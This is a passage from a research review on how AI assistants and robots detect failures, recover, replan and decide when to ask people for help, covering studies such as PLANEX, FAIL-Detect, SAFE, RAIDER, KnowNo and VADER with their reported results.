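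Acting first and checking afterward is sensible if the action is easy to undo and the agent changes course when corrected. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) suggests that models of the time were bad at changing course. It tested 15 language models on six kinds of task. The models received either the full instructions at once or the same instructions in pieces over several turns from a simulated user. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often filled the gaps with assumptions, attempted a complete answer too early, and then relied on that answer even as new information arrived. Most of the loss was in reliability, meaning that a model capable of a task succeeded at it less consistently.

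*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this interpretation, arguing that an early guess isn't simply an error because it gives the user something to correct. The simulated users didn't point out wrong assumptions, whereas a real person might have replied "No" after the first bad answer. Adding a step that rewrote the user's input to clarify their intention recovered much of the lost performance in a range of models, so the models could evidently do more of the tasks than the first experiment suggested. But neither result establishes how often real users notice a wrong assumption, and those who don't behave much like the simulated users.

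Simulated users can also be too patient. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users who could lose patience, and designed a study to test it on real people. Participants describe a picture they are shown so that an image generator can recreate it. The assistant asks up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants can stop answering whenever they like. The order of the questions matters because if the assistant starts with a trivial question, participants may stop before answering the one it most needs answered.

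### How questions change the user's checking

A good question gives the assistant information, but it may also make the user less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before they saw the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Everyone judged three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that stayed visible on the screen.

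In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock within a week. The assistant asks whether the user wants to install it personally or have someone else do it. If the user chooses to install it, the faulty recommendation is a lock that fits this preference but takes two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
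| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which the user named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The last difference could be due to chance. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They accepted more of both the correct and the faulty recommendations, and the gap between the two acceptance rates rose only from 22 to 24 percentage points. The questions therefore made people more willing to accept advice without making them much better at judging it.

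People were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 percent of recommendations with such a fault, for example in the installation of the lock, and 43 percent of those with a fault elsewhere. Apparently, a recommendation that reflects the user's own answer looks as if it has already been checked.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant matched its recommendations to people's answers, while those who were asked no questions got randomly chosen options, which would have suited them less well. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of feeling understood and getting a more suitable recommendation. Neither effect makes it safe to accept a lock that arrives a week late. An assistant that asks questions should also check its recommendation against the user's stated requirements, because the user has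 become less likely to do so.

### Handing a conversation to a person

In all of these experiments, the assistant asked its own user for help. An AI customer service agent can also hand the whole conversation to an employee. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied this on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024 (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). The experiment covered 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests, while still serving other customers themselves. The others handled every chat without the agent.

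Monitoring software escalated a supervised chat to the worker if the agent couldn't solve the problem or the customer expressed frustration. Workers could also take over on their own judgment.

Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But they gave much lower ratings to the kinds of chat the agent handled. The worker's intervention preserved the quality of service when the agent had met a problem beyond its abilities, but helped much less when the software had triggered the handoff in response to an unhappy customer.

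Wang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the workers, who put less effort into chats with frustrated customers. They sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions. Frustration is a late sign of failure because it appears only after the agent has let the customer down. When workers used their own judgment to step in before the customer became frustrated, their effort and the quality fell less.

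Alibaba randomized which workers had the agent, but not which chats they took over or when. Chats with angry customers may have been harder to save no matter who handled them, and workers may have stepped in early when they thought they would probably succeed. Customers rated only 17 percent of chats. The pay scheme may also have affected the results. Customer satisfaction didn't affect workers' pay for the kinds of chats the agent could handle, while their pay for other chats included a quality bonus. That could have discouraged effort after any handoff, but it doesn't explain why workers tried harder with technical problems than with unhappy customers.

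The agent also improved service for customers who never dealt with it. Workers who supervised it switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality. This average can hide a poor experience for customers whose chats the agent escalated too late.

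## Robot experiments on detecting failures and replanning

A failed robot action is often harder to retry than a sentence that a dialog system didn't understand, because the attempt may have changed the robot's surroundings. For example, a dropped block may have rolled away. The robot has to work out the current state of its surroundings before it can tell which parts of its plan still apply.

### How Shakey checked its plan

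The wheeled robot Shakey, the subject of research from 1966 through 1972 (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey The Robot*), used a table to detect failures and replan. Its planning program, STRIPS, described each action by the conditions it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the plan. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) says that PLANEX had to establish at every step whether the actions so far had produced the expected results, which part of the plan should run next, and whether that part could run in the current state of the world.

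The table records whether each condition an action needs was true at the start or produced by an earlier action. PLANEX can therefore look up everything that must be true at a given step for the rest of the plan to work.

Suppose the robot is in an office and has to place a box from the storeroom under the office window. Its plan has three steps: go to the storeroom, push the box into the office, and push it under the window. Leaving out the doorway, which doesn't change, the conditions are:

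| What must be true | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| The robot is in the office and the box is in the storeroom | Run all three steps |
| The robot and the box are in the storeroom | Run steps 2 and 3 |
| The robot and the box are in the office | Run step 3 |
| The box is under the window | Stop, because the task is done |

PLANEX uses the lowest row whose conditions are all true. If the push in step 2 fails and leaves the robot and the box in the storeroom, the robot retries the push. If the robot returns to the office without the box, it starts again from step 1. If someone has already put the box under the window, the robot skips the remaining steps. If the box has ended up in a third room, no row's conditions are all true, and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

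Fikes and colleagues also replaced the names of particular objects with variables, so that the robot could repeat a step with a different object. In an imaginary example, the robot is told to close a window and turn off a light. It plans to push a box to the window and climb onto the box, but finds another box already there. PLANEX substitutes this box for the original one and continues with the plan.

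The method checks conditions in the robot's internal model of the world, so it doesn't detect that the box has slipped away if the robot's sensors don't register it. The table also doesn't count attempts. If the box is stuck against the door frame, the second row stays true after every push, so the table keeps selecting the same push.

### Asking a vision-language model about the result

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can check results that are hard to express as logical conditions, such as whether a towel is neatly folded. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) describes a two-phase check. At regular intervals, a model receives the current camera view and a description of what the plan expects, then returns a verdict of success or failure with a confidence score. If the verdict is failure and the confidence reaches a set threshold, the robot stops and a second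 model looks for the cause and selects what to correct. Most steps succeed, so running a full diagnosis at every check would slow the robot down for little benefit.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model specifically for monitoring. The model receives the task instruction and the last eight observations from two or three cameras, and estimates the task's current phase, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. Each check takes about 0.2 seconds, though the alarm can come later if the failure isn't visible at first.

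The model learned from 25 hours of unlabeled robot recordings and a small set of labeled runs. With 52 labeled runs, it identified the phase of the task correctly 93 percent of the time, but its average precision at detecting failures (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds) was only 46 percent. With 100 labeled runs, average precision rose to 72 percent. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, given labeled examples in its prompt but no extra training, reached 33 percent.

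Cameras help detect failures because readings from a robot's own joints and gripper can be misleading. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies simulated runs in which a check based on these readings reports success although the object isn't where it should be. Only information about the object can reveal this kind of missed fault.

### Watching the control policy

Many newer robots use a learned control policy, a program trained on demonstrations that turns camera images directly into movements, instead of an explicit list of steps. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are policies that also take a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. Without explicit steps, there are few intermediate results to check, so a detector can compare the policy's inputs, actions or internal activity with those from earlier runs.

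*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that looks for unusual inputs. It learns only from successful runs, because failures are too varied to collect examples of every kind. Its best version uses a neural network to convert recent camera features and robot positions into a list of numbers. Familiar inputs produce numbers that look like random noise, mostly close to zero. The score is the sum of their squares, so a high score means the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

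Xu and colleagues compared FAIL-Detect with STAC, an earlier detector that looks for inconsistent actions. A policy typically plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC samples 256 possible plans at each step and measures how much they disagree with the previous ones where they overlap. This took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect using its best-performing score. In simulation, STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished.

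*SAFE* (2025) instead detects failures from the VLA's internal activity, which tends to move into the same region during failures on different tasks. A small network converts this activity into a failure score, adding less than a millisecond per step. It trains on both successful and failed runs, which need labels only for how they ended, not for when they started to go wrong.

Both FAIL-Detect and SAFE set their thresholds from successful runs. At each moment, the threshold is their average score at that point plus a margin. The margin is just wide enough that, if new runs resemble the old ones, no more than a chosen share of successful runs will trigger even one false alarm.

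### What the detection tests found

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with a two-armed robot. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing would give 50 percent. With the best detection score for each task, accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a designer would have to choose a detection score before knowing which one works best.

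The thresholds also worked less well when the real robot's surroundings changed. The researchers crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most versions of the detector raised too many false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed surroundings helped, but a robot facing an unexpected change wouldn't have such runs to use.

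SAFE mainly tested its detector on tasks left out of training. In simulation, the better of its two versions gave a random failed run a higher score than a random successful run 78 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative. The researchers also recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 real tasks and held out three randomly chosen tasks for testing. SAFE again did best, and in the examples shown, its alarms came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

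Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) show in *RESCUE* that such scores can be misleading. In their simulations, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When they considered only the early part of each run, one detector's score fell from 98 to 64 percent. They also built a detector similar to SAFE and set its threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but the rate on new runs was 26.5 percent.

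*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two failure signals, one that works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements and another that works better when the policy endlessly repeats an action. *RAFAIL* (2026) tries to separate harmless differences from real faults by tracking relationships that matter to the task, such as the position of an object relative to its target. On three real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 73.4 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the best alternative.

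### RAIDER: checking conditions before acting

The detectors above can raise an alarm, but most can't explain it well enough to support a new plan. RAIDER, described by Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà (2025), in *RAIDER*, uses a language model to look for problems before each action. Unlike PLANEX, it doesn't need a programmer to list every action's conditions in advance. It works in four stages:

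1. Ground: it links the words of the instruction to particular objects.
2. Ask: it generates questions about what could prevent the action.
3. Answer: it calls software tools that measure distances, check objects' states or find out what is blocking them.
4. Issue: it reports that the instruction is ambiguous, that the action isn't feasible, or that there is no problem, and explains why.

For example, a user asks for the item to the left of the laptop. A tool identifies the item as a book. RAIDER then checks whether anything is blocking the book and whether it is within reach. The tools find no obstruction and a distance of 0.98 meters, within the arm's 1.1-meter reach, so the robot can proceed.

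A supervising program checks the language model's messages for mistakes, such as calls to tools that don't exist, and warns the model when it finds one. It did so in 5.3 percent of test cases, and the model corrected itself in 86.8 percent of those.

If RAIDER finds a problem, another language model call turns its explanation of the problem into a recovery plan. For example, if the robot has to put a tomato in a pan but is holding an egg, the plan is to put the egg on a free table, ask where the tomato is, fetch it and place it in the pan.

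Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues tested RAIDER on 260 cases in a simulated household, using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. RAIDER identified 89.3 percent of cases correctly and gave a correct explanation in 88.8 percent, taking 4.5 seconds on average. The table compares its explanations with those from a fixed list of conditions and from a vision-language model given only an image and a question.

| Situation | RAIDER | Fixed conditions | Vision-language model |
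|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit the request | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| Target too far away | 86% | 0% | 11% |
| Target blocked | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Target missing | 91% | 14% | 36% |
| Target in the wrong state | 97% | 16% | 13% |
| Action doesn't suit the object | 68% | 26% | 32% |
| Problem with the robot, such as a full gripper | 85% | 63% | 11% |
| No problem | 92% | 46% | 69% |

The fixed list did badly partly because it couldn't interpret everyday language. RAIDER also benefited from tools that used the simulator's data about the objects and their states, which a real robot wouldn't have. When the researchers replaced the tools with the vision-language model, RAIDER was right less than half the time in five of the eight situations. Its success on a real robot would depend heavily on how well the robot can see.

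For the problems that RAIDER had explained correctly, 85.1 percent of the recovery plans generated from its explanations were valid. With a description of the whole scene instead of the explanation, 36.8 percent were valid. Adding the scene description to the explanation lowered the share from 85.1 to 69.0 percent, apparently because irrelevant details interfered with the model's planning. These figures measure whether a plan would work in principle, not whether a robot completed it.

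The researchers ran one demonstration on a real robot, which had to bring medicine to a patient. A chair blocked the way, there were several medicines, the right one was out of reach, the robot didn't recognize the patient, and the patient wasn't looking when the robot tried to hand over the medicine. The robot got past each problem with a person's help and delivered the medicine. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but one run is too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

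### From an alarm to a completed task

The tests of FAIL-Detect, SAFE, VLA-FAIL and RAFAIL measured only detection, so they can't show whether alarms helped a robot finish more tasks. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) measured this in simulation. Its detector, which resembles SAFE, predicts the probability of failure. When that probability passes a threshold, the controller moves the arm back along its recent path, and the unchanged policy tries again.

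Three vision-language-action models (VLAs) each attempted ten long tasks, with 250 runs per task. Runs with and without recovery had the same time limit, and time spent retreating counted toward it.

| Model | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

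Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using some of the same runs. On runs they had kept separate, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST were about the same, but π0.5 improved by only 0.7 percentage points.

On shorter tasks, where the models rarely failed, recovery helped less and sometimes slightly lowered the success rate. If S is the share of runs that would succeed anyway, F the share that would fail, b the fraction of successes that recovery disrupts, and c the fraction of failures that it rescues, the success rate changes by

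cF − bS

On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2 percent of the time. Disrupting 1 percent of those successes would lose more runs than rescuing every failure would save, so the threshold for detecting failures matters a great deal. In a separate test on recorded π0.5 runs, a threshold of 0.99 caught 80 percent of failures, with false alarms in 2.0 percent of successful runs. Lowering it to 0.9 caught 96 percent but raised the false-alarm rate to 6.1 percent.

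Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied how often a failing robot still has time to recover. They saved the simulation at regular intervals and repeatedly restarted it from each saved point, either letting the policy continue or first running a scripted recovery. The script pauses the robot, lowers and releases any held object, and pulls the arm back. Of 66 failures by the model OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 had any saved point from which continuing was judged likely to succeed at least half the time. With the scripted recovery, the number was 33.

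In failures where scripted recovery was possible at some point, the last opportunity for it typically came at step 64 of 220. A monitor that checked for a lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

A late alarm can still save time by ending a failing run, but false alarms can cancel out the benefit. The researchers assumed that resetting the scene takes ten times as long as a typical successful run. Stopping a failing run at step 133 saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 times the length of a reset, while each false alarm wasted about 1.24 times the length of a reset. Successful runs were also six times as common as failures. To break even, the monitor could therefore raise false alarms in only 1.0 percent of successful runs, but it raised them in 7.3 percent. Even for a detector that identified every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would be only about 3 percent.

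No monitor did clearly better than never intervening on the two main sets of tests, even when alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset. A SAFE-like monitor did reduce penalties in some tests where the researchers had made the policy fail more often. Landeg and Tambe's better results may partly reflect a different measure, since they counted finished tasks and did not penalize resets.

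Completed recoveries on real robots are rarer in this research. Ajith and colleagues ran 40 trials in which a two-armed robot picked up a reel, passed it from one arm to the other and packed it in a box. The monitor detected 15 of the 18 failures and raised no false alarms. Predefined recovery actions succeeded in 13 of the 15 detected cases, and the robot completed 35 of the 40 trials.

These results are good evidence that detection and recovery can work together on a physical task. But they include no trials without recovery, so the exact gain from recovery is unknown. Forty trials are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, which could matter if a false alarm had serious consequences.

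### How retries and new plans fail physically

The simplest physical failure is repeating an action that isn't working. After a failed push or grasp, the camera image may look almost the same as before, so the policy may produce almost the same movement. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) counted such loops on a small robot arm. The ACT policy never succeeded at sorting objects by color and got stuck in a repetition loop in 19 runs. Across four tasks, it recovered from only 2 of the 31 failures where it had a chance to recover. The best model, π0.5, recovered from 31 percent of such failures.

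A retry can also be harder than the first attempt. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' simulated runs, the robot grasped a block loosely and dropped it where it was hard to reach. The robot kept trying to pick it up until time ran out, although resetting the scene would have completed the task sooner. Moving the arm back doesn't help, because the block stays where it fell. Landeg and Tambe warn that the retreating arm may even push objects farther away. The system in *Recova* (2026) therefore checks that the scene is workable again before resuming the task.

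Replanning avoids repeating the same movement, but the new plan depends on the diagnosis. If a mug is hidden behind a cereal box and the robot concludes that the mug is missing, the robot may search the other rooms perfectly and still never find it. Nearly half of RAIDER's errors came from failing to make a necessary check, and about a quarter from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right information. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues tested recovery plans only for correctly explained problems, so their results don't show how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do.

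A correct diagnosis can also be too brief for replanning. When an object was blocked, only 56 percent of RAIDER's plans were valid. Adding a description of the scene raised this to 67 percent, but it made plans worse for most other problems. To clear an obstruction, the robot probably needs to know more about the surrounding objects, not just that one of them is in the way.

A recovery action that suits one kind of failure may be wrong for another. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements. In one such test, 50 of 51 failures had a point from which simply continuing would probably have worked, but only 43 had a point from which the scripted recovery probably would have. The script may have used time that the policy needed, or released an object that the robot was holding properly.

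A robot can keep recovering without getting closer to its goal. When Landeg and Tambe used a low threshold and let each retreat last up to 150 steps, π0.5's success rate fell from 94.7 to 92.8 percent, possibly because the retreats used up too much time. Their controller normally allows at most three retreats per run and waits between them. Varying the limit from one to five made no clear difference. RAIDER similarly stops looking for problems after 20 seconds.

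Such limits end the loop but leave the task unfinished, so the robot then needs a different strategy or outside help. In *Recova*, a person demonstrates a recovery if the robot has no suitable one, which resolves the immediate problem and adds to what the robot can do next time.

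## Robot experiments on asking people for help

A robot that has no suitable way to recover can ask a person for help. It needs to ask often enough to avoid acting on bad guesses, but not so often that it saves the person no work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo (short for "Know When You Don't Know"), a method for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. Many recent attempts to strike this balance build on it.

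### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. In KnowNo, a language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each option's letter becomes that option's score. KnowNo scores letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

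Because these scores can be overconfident, KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set a cutoff from past cases:

1. Collect N calibration cases, which are situations like those the robot will face, and have a person mark the correct option in each.
2. For each case, take the score p that the model gave to the correct option and calculate 1 − p. A high value means that the model thought the right answer was unlikely.
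3. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the N values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this value q.
4. In a new situation, keep every option that scores at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

With 400 calibration cases and an error rate of 15 percent, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st value is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2. If the options in a new situation score 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, two of them pass the cutoff, so the robot asks the user which one they want. If the scores are 0.75, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, only the first passes, so the robot acts without asking.

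The method works because the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Its value of 1 − p is therefore equally likely to take any of the 401 possible positions when ranked with the 400 calibration values. The correct option passes the cutoff whenever this value is no higher than the 341st calibration value, and the chance of that is at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent.

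This reasoning holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A worse model usually leads to a lower cutoff, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they tried GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favor the letters D and E. It still planned correctly in 87 percent of cases, but it needed help in 86 percent, compared with 67 percent for Google's PaLM 2.

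For a task with several steps, each calibration case is a sequence of steps, and p is the lowest score that any correct step received. The resulting cutoff applies at every step, while the error rate applies to the whole task. Longer tasks tend to have a lower cutoff because the model has more chances to give a correct step a low score.

### Success rates and help rates

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that takes the model's scores at face value and adds options to a set, starting with the most likely, until their scores sum to a chosen total. They set this total so that both methods planned equally well in simulation, then compared how often each asked for help. They also tested a third method that never asked for help.

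In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the language model knew only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed ambiguous instructions, such as the one about the bowl.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Scores at face value | 76% | 72% | 72% |
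| Sorting food | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Scores at face value | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the share of sorting tasks that the robot completed. The share of steps at which KnowNo asked for help was 14 percentage points lower than with the simpler method, but it still asked at least one question in 92 percent of the sorting tasks, so a person had to stay nearby. The help rates are high partly because the researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so these rates don't show how often a robot would ask in an ordinary kitchen.

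In simulation, the researchers also tried asking the model directly whether it was certain. This worked well at some success levels, but it didn't let the user choose an error rate. KnowNo came closest overall to its target of 85 percent success across three kinds of ambiguity, with 200 trials of each.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks if certain assumptions hold. But an unlucky set of calibration cases could make the cutoff too high. With 400 cases and a target of 85 percent, about one set in a hundred would give a true success rate below 81 percent. Ren and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter setting, so that 99 percent of calibration sets would meet the target.

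The guarantee applies to the average success rate over all tasks. A robot that always succeeds at the easiest 80 percent of tasks but at only a quarter of the rest still has a success rate of 85 percent. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much harm a failure can do. If a wrong option is the only one to pass the cutoff, the robot carries it out without asking.

The first assumption is that new tasks resemble the calibration cases. A home with different objects or habits might need a new set, and labeling 400 cases took the researchers between 1.5 and 4 hours.

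The second is that the person always gives the right answer. Suppose the robot asks for help in a share h of its tasks, each with one question, and the person answers a share w of those questions wrongly. The guaranteed success rate then drops to

1 − ε − hw

In the kitchen test, if the person answered one question in ten wrongly, the guarantee would fall from 85 to about 78 percent. A smaller ε wouldn't fully solve this, because the robot would ask more often and depend more on the person.

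The third assumption is that the robot perceives the relevant objects and carries out its chosen step. The assumption failed in the kitchen, where 87 percent of plans were correct but the robot completed 76 percent of tasks.

### Asking after a mismatch

KnowNo handles uncertainty before an action and doesn't check whether the action worked. To use it after a mismatch, a designer would need a way to detect the mismatch and describe it to the language model. The options would also have to include recovery actions, such as trying the grasp again or approaching from another side.

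The designer would also need calibration cases that follow a failure, each labeled with the correct response. KnowNo's calibration sequences assume that every earlier step was correct, so they contain no dropped blocks or jammed drawers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that conformal prediction also needs past and new cases to be interchangeable, which is less plausible when each decision affects the next.

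Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Their system, UPS, samples ten possible movements from the robot's control policy. A learned model of the world predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. UPS then applies conformal prediction to these descriptions, plus the option "none of the above":

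- If one movement passes the cutoff, the robot carries it out.
- If several options pass, it asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over the controls, and the policy learns from the correction.

In one example, the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten candidate movements lead to the right-hand hole, a vision-language model tends to pick that hole and overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed. UPS avoids this by having the model list what the user might mean before it scores the options. Simply telling the model to reason step by step made it treat almost every request as ambiguous, and in some tests it asked for clarification nearly every time.

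With UPS, a person controlled the robot for about 6 percent of the steps in a cup-moving task, compared with 10 percent when people decided when to step in and 16 percent when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. For inserting a block, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 percent. Each clarifying question in UPS counts as one step of human control, which favors a method that asks questions. Yuan and colleagues also didn't compare the methods at equal success rates, so the results don't establish that UPS needs less help for the same success.

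UPS can detect that a task is beyond the robot's abilities by predicting the result. If the block slips in a way the world model didn't predict, the robot still needs a separate check to detect the slip.

### Asking another robot first

VADER, a system that Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues (2024) built at Google, asks for help after it observes a problem. Each step in its plan includes a question about the expected result or about a condition for the next step, such as "is the table clear for wiping?" A vision-language model answers the question from the robot's camera image, and the language model that plans the task uses the answer to decide whether to try again, change the plan or ask for help.

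In VADER, a robot asks for help by posting a task to an online service that connects robots and people. The system prioritizes help from another robot to limit interruptions to people. If the robot needs a person, it asks the nearest one out loud.

In a pilot test, a robot with a wiping tool had to clean a table that had a soda can on it. It couldn't pick up the can, so it asked a robot with a gripper to remove it. The pair completed the task in 6 of 11 trials. Four of the five failures came from hardware faults and one from a mistake in detecting clutter. One successful trial took 11 minutes, including 4 minutes that the wiping robot spent waiting for the other robot.

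The researchers also tested VADER with 19 people in an office kitchen, where two chairs blocked the robot's way. One version of the robot asked the person for help, and the other didn't. The version that asked always completed its task but took more than 15 minutes, while the other gave up after about 5. The version that asked spent over 65 percent of its time waiting for responses from a language model in the cloud.

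Participants agreed much more strongly that they had been able to help the robot when it asked (4.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.53 when it didn't). Their trust in the robot and their willingness to work with it again didn't differ significantly between the two versions. Neither did their ratings of its success, even though only one version had a way past the chairs. The study found no sign that asking made the robot seem less competent, but it was small and could have missed moderate differences.

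When several robots plan together, they also need to identify which of them is unsure. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to teams. Treating the team as one large robot quickly becomes impractical as robots are added. Five robots with ten possible actions each would have 100,000 combinations to score at every step.

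Wang and colleagues' planner, S-ATLAS, has the robots choose one after another, with each taking the earlier choices into account. Each robot has only its own ten options to consider, so if more than one option passes the cutoff, it is clear which robot needs help. Before asking a person, the planner can have the robots choose in a different order, which may resolve the uncertainty. The researchers report that S-ATLAS asked for help less often than a centralized version of KnowNo, especially in larger teams. The guarantee for S-ATLAS covers the whole team's plan but still assumes that the robots carry out every action without error.

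### Fewer questions at the same success rate

KnowNo uses its language model without further training, so it asks for help more often when the model spreads its scores over several options. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model to produce clearer scores. It repeatedly recalculates the cutoff during training and penalizes the model when both the correct option and a wrong one pass. The penalty mostly disappears when the correct option fails to pass, so the model first learns to get the correct option past the cutoff and then to avoid unnecessary questions.

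The experiment used a small model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, to direct a simulated robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The table compares its results with those of the same model after ordinary training.

| Target success rate | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Tasks with no questions, ordinary training | Tasks with no questions, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
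| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The two versions produced correct plans at nearly the same rate. At the 95 percent target, both were right 98.7 percent of the time. This is good evidence that a robot can ask less without planning worse, at least in a simple simulated world. The benefit shrinks as the target gets stricter. Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement, since the untrained model asked for help at every step. Both versions also exceeded their targets, so they still asked more questions than they needed to.

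Another way to ask people fewer questions is to query a second language model first. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) does this when translating instructions into formal logic for a robot. If more than one option passes the first model's cutoff, the second model produces its own set, and the system keeps only the options in both. For example, if the first set is "left bin, right bin" and the second is "right bin, floor", only "right bin" remains, so the system doesn't need to ask the person.

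Using two models makes the guarantee harder to meet. If each model's set contains the correct option 95 percent of the time, both sets may contain it as little as 90 percent of the time, so each model needs a lower error rate. The second model also can't correct a mistake that both models make.

A robot can also ask fewer questions while it is still learning a task. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), a simulated arm asked for feedback only when its progress stalled or reversed. It learned to pick up a cube about as reliably as an arm that always asked, with about half the feedback. The result concerns training, so it doesn't show how often the robot would need help afterward.

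### Making the request specific

A person who hears "please help me" has to work out what the robot was doing and what went wrong. KnowNo's questions avoid this because they list the remaining options, such as the plastic bowl and the metal bowl. A robot that needs physical help has to describe what the person should do.

In *Recovering from failure by asking for help*, Knepper, Tellex and colleagues (2015) developed a robot that bases its request for help on the failure it has detected. In one example, it asks for "the white table leg that is on the black table". Once the person has fixed the problem, the robot continues by itself.

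Most language software for robots starts with a person's words and works out which object they refer to. The researchers' program works in the opposite direction. It starts with the action it needs and uses a model of how people connect phrases to objects to find words that a listener would interpret correctly. If there are three white legs in the room, a listener asked for "the white table leg" has a one in three chance of choosing the right one. Adding "on the black table" removes the ambiguity if only one of the legs is there.

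In an online evaluation and a user study, people helped more effectively after specific requests than after fixed ones. However, a specific request depends on the robot's diagnosis being correct. If the robot mistakes a jammed gripper for a missing table leg, the person will bring another leg, which the robot still won't be able to hold.

Srinivasan and Takayama found that a robot's politeness strategy affected how willing people were to help it, according to *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026).

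### Choosing whom to interrupt

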